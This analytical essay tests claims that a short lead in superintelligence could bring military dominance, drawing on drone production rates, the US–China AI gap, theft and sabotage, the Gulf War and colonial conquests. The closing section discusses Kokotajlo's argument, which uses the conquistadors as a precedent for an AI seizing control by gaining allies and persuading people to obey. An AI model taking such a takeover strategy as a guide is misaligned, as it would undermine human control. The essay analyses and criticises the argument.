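Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so his figures may well be too slow for the world Aschenbrenner describes. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output doubling every week before natural resources limit growth. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases. At first AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build products atom by atom. The first phase could begin as soon as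 the AI was good enough, because the workers already exist. Weekly doubling is much more speculative, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself even once a year.

Experience would also make robots cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by about 20% each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, costs would fall by slightly more than half, as if ten times as many robots had already been built. After that one-time drop, further savings would again depend on how quickly the total number of robots doubled.

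Slow growth at the start is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, the economy's output would take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce, though robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A rival two years behind could have superintelligence by then.

### How long a billion drones would take

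Growing from four million drones a year to a billion is a 250-fold increase, which takes almost exactly eight doublings. If Zelensky is right and Ukraine already makes ten million, it takes between six and seven. The time required depends mostly on the speed of doubling:

| Doubling time | From 4 million a year | From 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 33 months (recent world trend for drones) | 22 years | 18 years |
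| 16 months (slow wartime surge) | 10.6 years | 8.9 years |
| 12 months (Binder's automated economy) | 8 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 months (fast wartime surge) | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 months | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 month (Shulman's fastest case) | 8 months | 7 months |

These are times to reach a production rate, but the size of an arsenal depends on the total built. If output doubled every quarter, a country that started at four million drones a year would have built only about 360 million by the time its output reached a billion a year. Its total would pass one billion about four months later.

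Only the last two rows fit within a lead of two or three years. A doubling every three months is nearly twice as fast as American output of synthetic rubber and tanks grew in the Second World War, and it would have to continue for eight doublings, or two years. The first new factories would also take at least six months to open, bringing the total to at least two and a half years. Denain and Rivière think that without robots that build robots, world production could plausibly reach 100 to 200 million drones a year within three years of a surge in demand. They call 300 to 500 million ambitious and think a billion would be hard to reach.

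Yet 100 million drones a year is 25 times what Ukraine made in 2025, and Scharre says Ukraine's drones already cause most Russian casualties, so the leader may not need billions against an army without nuclear weapons. The mouse-sized drones that Aschenbrenner imagines sabotaging nuclear missiles would use much less material than an FPV drone, but no country makes anything like them by the million. Their manufacturers would therefore start far below four million a year and need more than eight doublings to reach a billion.

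### What wartime priority could change

A natural objection is that the American figures come from peacetime, and that in a race for superintelligence the government would act as it did in 1942, when car makers switched to military vehicles. More recently, the Pentagon spent years failing to buy enough armoured vehicles to protect soldiers from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007. Scharre points out that the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, so a shortage of money can't explain why America makes so few drones.

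A determined government can fix slow contracts and uncertain budgets, as the objection says. But the growth rates from the Second World War already reflect wartime priority. Such priority might take American drone output from its present slow pace to a doubling every 6 to 16 months, and any faster growth would have to come from AI. Some delays also persist in wartime. Scharre expects the United States to need years to replace the interceptors it fired at Iranian missiles and drones.

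A government would also have to mobilise before the war, based on a forecast about AI. Pentagon leaders under both Biden and Trump called cheap drones a priority, but the results were poor because officials can announce a priority without placing large, steady orders. Switching car plants to weapons production would be a much bigger step, which the rival would notice and could copy.

### Whether the leader in AI would also lead in manufacturing

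The United States has the leading AI companies, but China is better placed to build robots and drones. Chinese firms supply about 80% of the world's small and medium civil drones and their parts, according to a RUSI estimate that 최 cites. One Chinese company, Unitree, makes about 40% of the world's four-legged robots. Chinese manufacturers sell such robots for less than a tenth of the price of the best-known American brand. China can also build a factory in less than half the time most Western countries need.

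Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that if China can do one thing better than America, "it's building stuff". He uses this to warn that China could power enough chips to compete in AI, but it is just as relevant to whether an American lead in AI would produce more weapons. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

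How much a larger industrial base helps depends on the speed of the explosion. Suppose output in both countries doubles every *T* years once they have the necessary AI, and the leader starts *L* years earlier. The head start then multiplies the leader's output, relative to its rival's, by:

2^(*L* / *T*)

If industry doubles every year, a two-year lead multiplies a country's industry by four, the figure Binder gives. A rival that began with four times as much suitable industry would end up level. If industry doubles every quarter, the same lead multiplies it by 256, and the rival's larger base would hardly matter. The faster industry grows, the more an early start matters relative to the number of factories each country began with.

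Drones show how large the initial difference can be. China's six million a year is 120 times the US Army's 50,000, or nearly seven doublings. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would make up only two of them. This comparison understates US capacity, because the United States could convert its large car industry and buy drones from its allies. The Pentagon has already ordered 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company, according to UA.News. Binder also thinks an automated economy could grow almost anywhere because it would not need a large population, so the leader could put its AI to work in friendly countries with stronger manufacturing. Japan, for example, has long-established makers of precision gearboxes for robots.

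The formula also assumes that both countries grow at the same speed. If China builds its factories faster, an early American advantage would shrink once China had similar AI. Before then, China could refuse to sell motors and other parts to American drone and robot makers, which would have to use part of the lead to build up their own suppliers.

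## How long a lead would last and what rivals could do meanwhile

A leader needs time to build factories, replace foreign suppliers and equip its forces. Two to five years is a rough guide, based on Pimpale's estimate of the time needed to prepare a disarming strike. As far as outsiders can measure, no country has yet had a lead in AI that long.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That comparison includes no Chinese models from after 2025, but a later score fits the pattern. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly below a Google model from five months earlier and slightly above an OpenAI model from eight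 months earlier.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces. At that lag, a state with no AI developers of its own could get a model as good as the best closed one about four months later, if it had the chips to run it. The estimate doesn't measure the gap between countries, since American companies publish some open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed.

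Four months may be too low. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at eight points and finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year, which makes the gap nearly seven months. Irregular release dates cause some of this uncertainty. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader, so the delay depends on whether one compares it with the earlier leader that scored just above it or just below it. Public tests may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private tests. In hacking, the skill that matters most to the claim about a lead of months, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months in October 2026.

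Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in score can still take months to make up, and a lag of only a few months can leave a large difference in score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older in June, yet the best American model already scored 60 to its 51.

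These figures don't cover models that companies haven't released or the number of copies of a model a country could run. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output a country's chips can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect those chips to national use in an emergency.

### How a few months could matter more

At the present pace, a seven-month delay corresponds to about eight points on Epoch's index. If AI research ran ten times faster, the same delay would correspond to about 80 points. By comparison, the index rose only 33 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Nobody designed the index for such an extrapolation, but it illustrates how the gap in capability could become enormous even if the delay stayed the same.

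Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running at once, each doing first-rate research at 100 times human speed. They think the first state to have this capability might keep its advantage for years, or indefinitely. But if progress soon levelled off, a rival seven months behind would catch up seven months after the leader reached the plateau.

The leader's weapons would improve much less in that time. By the gap formula given earlier, a seven-month lead at ten times the old pace would put its weapons only about five years ahead. An intelligence explosion could therefore give the leader vastly better AI well before it had vastly better armed forces.

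### Theft

A rival might avoid most of the delay by stealing the leader's AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that no project can be perfectly secure, because people make mistakes, take bribes or change their loyalties. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Strict surveillance and isolated computers would help, but might drive away the best researchers. Putting the whole project in one place would also make it easier to destroy.

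The atomic comparison probably understates the danger of losing a lead to theft. Soviet spies obtained information about the American bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until 1949, partly because it still had to produce the plutonium. A rival that steals an AI's weights has the finished system and needs only the chips to run it.

Stolen model weights would age quickly during an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran ten times faster than before, a model stolen three months ago would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. A rival would have to keep stealing new models, or steal the research methods and continue the work itself. It would also need enough chips, since with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model.

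Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Espionage seems most likely to end a lead that has to last a long time, since a leader that needs two years to build its forces has to prevent every major theft throughout that period.

### Sabotage and attack

Better security doesn't solve the leader's problem, according to Katzke and Futerman, because a rival that can't steal the AI may attack the project instead. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. A state could then race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held:

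- Its nuclear-armed rivals had not realised what superintelligence would mean.
- It could hide how close it was.
- Its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

Katzke and Futerman reject the first condition because the usual reason for racing is that rivals are racing too. That is not enough to reject it, since a government might race while its rival was inattentive, for fear that the rival would start paying attention later. They think secrecy would fail because rivals could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But a rival that can see a data centre may not know what the AI inside can do. The third condition requires a very close race, which would leave the leader no time for safety work and rule out the long lead that Aschenbrenner's main claim depends on.

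Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and they want the threat of sabotage to deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres and, as a last resort, start a wider war.

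The leader would have trouble protecting its AI projects from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues say that missile defences can't currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that building data centres underground could take three to five times as long as building them above ground. Covert sabotage is hard to detect because training runs often give unpredictable results anyway. To stop such attacks from growing into a war, they want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

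In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that this kind of deterrence already exists. He argues that each side would have to believe the other took superintelligence seriously, would try to stop its rival from building it, and would either succeed or start a total war. He thinks sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, because developers keep backups, and will get harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. Bombing data centres might work better but could lead to nuclear war.

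If a rival's sabotage delayed the leader by four months, it would remove more than half of a seven-month lead but only a ninth of a three-year lead, though the rival could try again. The leader could sabotage the rival's project in return, which might restore the original gap.

### When attacking would make sense

Pruet and colleagues consider three ways AI might improve. If its benefits appear gradually, the trailing state loses by attacking and can wait. If AI brings a decisive advantage abruptly, waiting may be worse than war. In an intermediate case, AI becomes extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and stays ordinary at others. In all three cases, a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond.

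A simple calculation shows how the incentives change. Let *r* be the amount by which an attack lowers the chance that the leader comes to dominate the trailing state, and *w* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. Let *D* and *N* be the harm that the trailing state expects from domination and from nuclear war. Attacking makes sense if:

*r* × *D* > *w* × *N*

Suppose the trailing state considers domination half as bad as nuclear war, and an attack would raise the chance of nuclear war by ten percentage points. The attack is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than 20 points. If progress is gradual and the chance of domination is only 5%, even an attack that eliminates the danger is a mistake. If a sudden breakthrough has raised that chance to 60%, an attack that removes just over a third of the danger is worthwhile. Covert sabotage that raises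 the chance of nuclear war by one point needs to lower the chance of domination by only slightly more than two points.

This calculation doesn't account for what the trailing state may not know. An abrupt breakthrough gives that state the strongest reason to attack but the least time to notice. A gradual advantage gives it plenty of time. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would rarely become decisive, because other states would start their own projects and keep up, and any that couldn't would see defeat coming and interfere. Pruet and colleagues are less worried about gradual progress because in their example the trailing state never loses too much by waiting. The lead in Aschenbrenner's main claim grows over one to three years and ends in dominance, which would give a rival both a reason to attack and time to do so.

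The trailing state might threaten war before starting one. Its threat would be most credible early, while its missiles still worked and the leader's new weapons weren't ready. Katzke and Futerman worry that a limited cyber or conventional attack might look containable and so be more tempting. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of how real governments would act, because its players accepted from the start that AI would transform everything.

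### Building more weapons or making a deal

A rival could also enlarge its nuclear arsenal, but building warheads takes years. If the lead were short, the rival would have to rely on quicker measures, such as launch on warning.

Katzke and Futerman prefer a deal in which both sides agree not to build superintelligence. They think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would too. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should also hold back if 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above one in nine.

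This encouraging result depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were more than 10, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. They give it a low value because the winner might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such dangers don't restrain states once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when a state compares deploying its AI now with letting the rival go first. This assumes that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If waiting gave both sides time to make their AI safer, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan also expects inspections to slow a race during development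 but to become unstable near the end, when a small violation could decide who wins. He suggests a promise to share the benefits, which would make coming second more bearable.

### Rivals that do nothing

States have often let a dangerous rival grow stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Mowshowitz adds that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop it getting the bomb.

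In those cases a strong state let a weaker one acquire a deterrent. A state about to lose its own deterrent would have much more at stake. The Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 is a closer comparison, because only the United States had nuclear weapons then. The Soviet Union spied on the American project and built its own bomb without attacking the United States. But it also had a huge army in Europe, and it never faced losing a nuclear deterrent.

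Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless, and they think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### A lead of months and a lead of years

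A lead of about seven months would give the leader less than a third of the minimum time Pimpale allows for preparing a disarming strike. Its rival would also have little time, but would only need to keep its existing missiles working until its own AI caught up. Such a lead could be decisive only if hacking disabled those missiles. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months depends on this, and the measured gaps don't show whether hacking could do it.

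A lead of two or three years might be enough to build new forces, but it would be three to five times as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models. The leader could try to extend its lead by keeping its best models secret and denying its rivals advanced chips. It would have to guard those secrets for years while its factories and satellites gave its rivals growing reason to steal, sabotage, rearm or threaten war. The rivals might hesitate, as governments often have, so a long lead could still become decisive, but the leader couldn't count on them to wait.

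## What the 1991 Gulf War shows about technological superiority

The Gulf War is Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead of two or three years could be decisive. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out the following February. Aschenbrenner's figures for the coalition's victory are roughly right, but he makes the Iraqi army sound much stronger than it was. Analysts also still disagree about how much of the coalition's success was due to technology.

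### Checking the figures

*Victory Misunderstood* (1996), an article in *International Security* by the military analyst Stephen Biddle, draws on the official histories and relies heavily on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a five-volume study that the US Air Force commissioned. Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) re-examines Iraq's troop strength, and Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) estimates the number of Iraqi dead.

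| | Situational Awareness | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition dead | 292 | 240 (Biddle) |
| Coalition tanks lost | 31 | 15 (Biddle, citing the Pentagon's official history) |
| Iraqi tanks destroyed | over 3,000 | about 3,200 (calculated from Biddle's figures) |
| Iraqi military dead | 20,000–50,000 | 20,000–26,000 (Conetta); a few thousand at most (Mueller) |
| Iraqi troops facing the ground attack | about as many as the coalition had | 183,000–220,000, against 795,000 |

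The higher figures for coalition losses probably include accidents and tanks hit by their own side. Either way, the losses were tiny.

The 100-hour ground war followed six weeks of bombing, which Aschenbrenner doesn't mention. According to the GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), coalition aircraft flew about 40,000 strike missions and dropped 85% of the daily tonnage that the United States dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Biddle's figures imply that Iraq began with about 3,850 tanks in the area and lost about 1,850 of them to air attacks. The coalition's strongest corps then destroyed up to 1,350 more. Iraq had therefore lost more than half of the 3,000 tanks before the ground war began, so comparing that total with the coalition's 31 greatly exaggerates how one-sided the tank battles were.

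Aschenbrenner's account of the Iraqi army is less reliable. He calls it the fourth-largest in the world and says the coalition barely matched its numbers, but Mueller ranks it sixth at best. American commanders put Iraqi strength at 545,000 by counting divisions, many of which were badly short of men. The Air Power Survey later estimated that Iraq had no more than 336,000 troops in the area when the bombing began, and 200,000 to 220,000 when the ground attack began. A congressional report put the second figure at 183,000.

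The coalition therefore outnumbered the Iraqis by about four to one, though its total presumably included many support troops. Across the theatre as a whole, it had the advantage of three or five to one that Aschenbrenner says an attacker would normally need against an entrenched army.

Estimates of the Iraqi dead are much less certain. Conetta attributes about 9,000 deaths to the bombing of troops in the field and 8,000 to 10,500 to ground operations. He gets most of the rest by assuming between 1.5 and three deaths at each of 2,000 bases and other fixed targets. He puts civilian deaths at about 3,500.

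### Bombs, morale and better tanks

The usual explanation for such a one-sided war is technology. Stealth aircraft and precision weapons helped destroy Iraq's air defences. American M1A1 tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through blowing sand. Satellite navigation let the coalition cross open desert, while Iraqi units stayed near roads for fear of getting lost. But only about 6,000 of the roughly 165,000 munitions that aircraft used against ground forces and related targets were precision weapons.

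Lewis, in *The Persian Gulf War*, says without qualification that air power won the war. A passage Biddle quotes from the more cautious Air Power Survey says Iraq's loss of equipment "was not decisive in any direct way", because Iraq never ran out of tanks or guns.

Bombing may have done more damage by making soldiers desert. The Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates* reported an early American estimate that 40% of the army had deserted in five weeks. Conetta puts the number of deserters at 150,000. Mueller thinks most of them left before the bombing began, because many soldiers never came back from the generous leave Iraq gave them. He also thinks the army had little will to fight anyone, and that the war mainly showed how easy it is to defeat an enemy with poor leadership and morale.

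Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, argues that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary". He credits the training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait. According to *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a Defense Statecraft blog post that finds his evidence inconclusive, Press thinks the bombing failed to cripple Iraqi movement, communications, supplies, morale or weapon numbers.

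The Iraqis' behavior after six weeks of bombing supports Press on several of these points. Once the ground war began, Iraq moved about five divisions, with at least 600 tanks, into the path of the main American attack. These troops had ample food and ammunition, and they fought back. This also counts against Mueller's explanation, although he is probably right about the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers.

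### Why Biddle rejects a single cause

Biddle set out to explain the coalition's loss rate, which was less than one death for every 3,000 soldiers. That was under a tenth of Israel's rate in its one-sided victory in the 1967 Six-Day War, and under a twentieth of Germany's in the invasions of Poland and France. The most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

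Better tanks do not seem to explain the low losses, because units without them did not suffer more. Two divisions of US Marines fought mainly with M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, most of which had neither thermal sights nor modern armour. They lost fewer tanks than the Army, even as a share of their strength, although some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they attacked fought hard. Thinly armoured troop carriers also fought at close range and survived.

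Good tanks don't guarantee victory either. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s had almost always lost to an expert opposing force that simulated Soviet-made T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had.

But a difference in skill can't be the whole explanation, because there were similar differences in earlier wars. British troops were far more skilled than the Italians they beat in North Africa in 1941, and Royal Marines were far more skilled than the Argentine conscripts they fought in 1982. In both cases the winners' loss rate was at least ten times the coalition's.

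Biddle concludes that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Better weapons made every Iraqi mistake much more damaging, and well-trained coalition crews could exploit the mistakes. Bombing contributed indirectly. Iraqi crews learned to stay out of their tanks, which were the aircraft's main targets, so many tanks were empty when ground forces surprised them. The Marines estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front had nobody inside, which helps explain how the Marines did so well with old tanks.

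### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's most detailed case is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February. Three American cavalry troops, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, during a sandstorm. The first troop, with nine tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 in all. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle, and the Americans lost a second to friendly fire.

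The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand showed the Americans where to aim without stopping American shells. Their forward observers also failed to warn them. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

Researchers reconstructed the battle in enough detail to rerun it on a computer, changing one thing at a time. Biddle compared the historical case with seven variations. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

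| Case | US thermal sights | US air supremacy | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | yes | yes | both | 2 |
| A | yes | yes | neither | almost 50 |
| B | yes | yes | no warning | 5 |
| C | yes | yes | poor positions | about 2 |
| D | no | yes | poor positions | 39 |
| E | no | yes | both | 16 |
| F | no | no | both | 40 |
| G (US units strung out) | yes | yes | both | more than 25 |

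When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles and destroyed only about 30, despite their technology. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander sees a target. The Iraqis couldn't see far in the sandstorm, so their tanks stayed hidden from the American thermal sights until the two sides were close.

Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because the other still gave the Americans an easy way to win. Similarly, a defender facing superintelligence might gain little from hiding its missile launchers well if their radios gave them away.

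### What the critics say

Case A requires much more than better digging. The simulation, Janus, gives everyone American-quality crews unless the user programs in mistakes. Biddle says in a note that the defenders in case A were therefore almost the equals of American soldiers, but in Iraqi tanks. The Army ran its own simulations with a simpler improvement, putting the tanks' hulls below ground but leaving their turrets always exposed. Its results were much closer to those with one mistake left uncorrected. The figure of almost 50 is therefore an estimate of what a nearly perfect defence might do, and few armies could have managed such a defence.

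In 1997 Thomas Mahnken, Barry Watts and Thomas Keaney objected that Biddle had built a theory on a simulation of one brief battle and neglected air power. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulation took up eight of his article's 40 pages, and that his theory included air power as part of technology. The comparison between the Marines and the Army, for instance, doesn't depend on the simulation. But it can't isolate the effect of better tanks, since the Marines had the same aircraft overhead.

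Press made a different objection that year, arguing that technology and skill were each enough to win easily, so neither was essential. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al Batin, he said, Iraqi tanks hit M1A1s at close range but couldn't penetrate their armour. Biddle answered that repelling an attack is easier than assaulting a prepared position. He added that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al Batin scored at most 11 hits, so the battle was a poor test of how M1A1s would fare against skilled defenders. Iraqi fire still destroyed four M1A1s, he noted, by hitting their thinner side and rear armour.

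Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle asked why the coalition's losses were the lowest in history, and Press asked why the war was so one-sided. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only a victory with losses the winner will accept. According to Mueller, Washington had set a limit of about 9,000 American casualties. Ten times as many coalition deaths would have been 2,400, a loss rate close to Israel's in 1967, and the coalition would probably have accepted that. So even if Biddle is right that Iraqi mistakes made the losses so low, technology might have won the war with tolerable losses against a somewhat better army. Against an excellent one, Biddle expects losses at least as high as the prewar forecasts.

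### How far the lesson stretches

Biddle suspects that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment, because its soldiers would have used it no better than their own. If so, the war is poor evidence that a technology gap of 20 to 30 years produces such a victory.

Biddle's argument does not extend to cavalry with bayonets facing a modern army. Press had accused him of implying that another hundred years of Iraqi weapons development would make no difference. Biddle replied that it would, and that gross inferiority would have been disabling in any era. Skill can make up for worse tank sights, but a brigade from the 1890s has no weapon that can stop a tank.

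The coalition also enjoyed unusually good conditions:

- It had more than five months to bring in troops and supplies through modern Saudi ports and airfields, and Iraq made no serious attempt to stop it.
- The war took place largely in open desert, which offered little cover from aircraft.
- Iraq had no nuclear weapons and didn't use its chemical ones.
- The coalition wanted only to free Kuwait, so it didn't have to occupy Iraq. When the United States did that in 2003, it faced years of insurgency.

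According to *Lessons of the Gulf War*, people with a sense of history could hardly think of a regular war in which the odds had so favoured one side from the start. Biddle thinks the desert mattered less than people often suppose, and that the United States could win elsewhere with losses as low against an equally unskilled army. But an attacker doesn't choose how skilled its enemy is. China's army studied the war closely, and The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that the army drew mainly technical and organisational lessons and undervalued training. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can only guess how well its army would do.

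A rival that dispersed its forces would be harder to destroy. Conetta estimates that 42 days of bombing killed about 2.5% of the Iraqi troops who were dug in and spread out. When Iraqi columns fled Kuwait by road, aircraft killed 6% to 10% of the men in a single day, roughly a hundred times the daily rate among the dug-in troops.

The comparison with Iraq is weakest when the rival has nuclear weapons. The coalition's aircraft controlled the sky over a desert for six weeks, yet about half of Iraq's tanks survived. War on the Rocks says the air campaign crushed Iraq's air defences for the loss of 40 aircraft but failed to isolate Saddam Hussein or stop him directing his forces. Sensors and weapons have improved enormously since then, but a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to be almost perfect. A nuclear power also wouldn't have to wait, as Iraq did, while an invasion force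 spent five months gathering nearby.

### Whether superintelligence would supply the skill

The coalition's skill in 1991 came from years of training, which a state can't buy the way it buys tanks. Superintelligence could let an attacker get gunnery and coordination from software, so that every drone in a self-steering force would be as skilled as the best one. Such a force would be much less likely to straggle into battle like the American units in case G, whose losses rose more than tenfold. The attacker would then have both better weapons and better skill, the combination that Biddle thinks produced the extreme result in the Gulf.

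New weapons can also turn good practice into a mistake. Digging a tank into the ground makes sense against other tanks, but it could be fatal against cheap drones attacking from above. Even a highly trained defender can make such errors if nobody on its side has seen the new weapon. Biddle's rule that skill can cancel an advantage in technology therefore works best when each side knows roughly what weapons the other has.

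AI might also help the defender, even if the defender's AI was a few years behind the attacker's. Fixing the two Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting required no advanced technology. Any competent adviser could have told the brigade to dig in its tanks and to treat an observer's silence as a warning. It is harder to get tired or frightened soldiers to take such precautions every time, and the simulations suggest that taking most of them isn't enough.

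## What colonial conquests and insurgencies show about extreme gaps

Iraq's army in 1991 was a few decades behind the coalition's. Colonial wars are the closest historical cases to cavalry with bayonets facing a modern army. Between about 1500 and 1914, European forces often fought people who had no guns, or much worse ones, and usually won. But they relied heavily on local allies and sometimes lost. After the First World War, they found it much harder to keep control of the people they had conquered.

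### Three conquests with very few men

Aschenbrenner takes his conquistador examples from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post by Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo argues there that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He also says that he isn't a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him until the capital rose in revolt. The Spaniards fought their way out in mid-1520 with heavy losses. In 1521 Cortés attacked the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took it.

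Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, fewer than the roughly 300 that Aschenbrenner claims. Pizarro captured the emperor by ambushing him at a meeting, then ruled through puppet rulers. The Spanish did not gain full control until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He wanted to control trade, so he left the inland empires alone. He also failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. Aschenbrenner therefore exaggerates when he writes that the Portuguese "conquered the Indian Ocean".

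Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these conquests but doesn't fully explain them. He doubts 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them well and gone home. He guesses the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

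In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies who help win the next one. In the discussion afterwards, he said he would have expected the conquistadors' equipment to let them beat a force perhaps ten times their size. They actually defeated empires about 10,000 times their size. Allies explain much of the difference, since at least 98% of Cortés's army was native by the final assault on the Aztec capital.

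### Disease, allies and civil war

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that European diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox swept through Mexico after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he returned. It killed soldiers and commanders and left the survivors weak. The Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been vastly larger than the Spanish force. He added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

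His reply about numbers is not very convincing, because an army that loses 90% of its men probably loses far more than 90% of its strength and may have nobody left who can give orders. Afonso's case is better evidence that Europeans could win without an epidemic, but his aims were much more modest. In Mexico, both the epidemic and the great alliance against the Aztecs came between the Spanish defeat and the Spanish victory, so we can't tell from the order of events which mattered more. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies.

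People also disagree about how large the technology gap was. Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. But neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had steel, gunpowder or horses, and infantry who have never faced a cavalry charge tend to run. The Incas did learn, and a few years after the conquest, rebels under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though they failed to retake the capital.

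None of this is good evidence about a war between two modern states. Most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs came from neighbouring peoples and had much the same weapons as the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner uses the conquests to argue that a small group with superintelligence might seize a country from within, and they are more relevant to that claim. A leading state might also use superintelligence to turn a rival's generals or provinces against its government. But capturing the ruler, which worked well in Mexico and Peru, would be less effective against a nuclear power whose submarine crews could retaliate without him.

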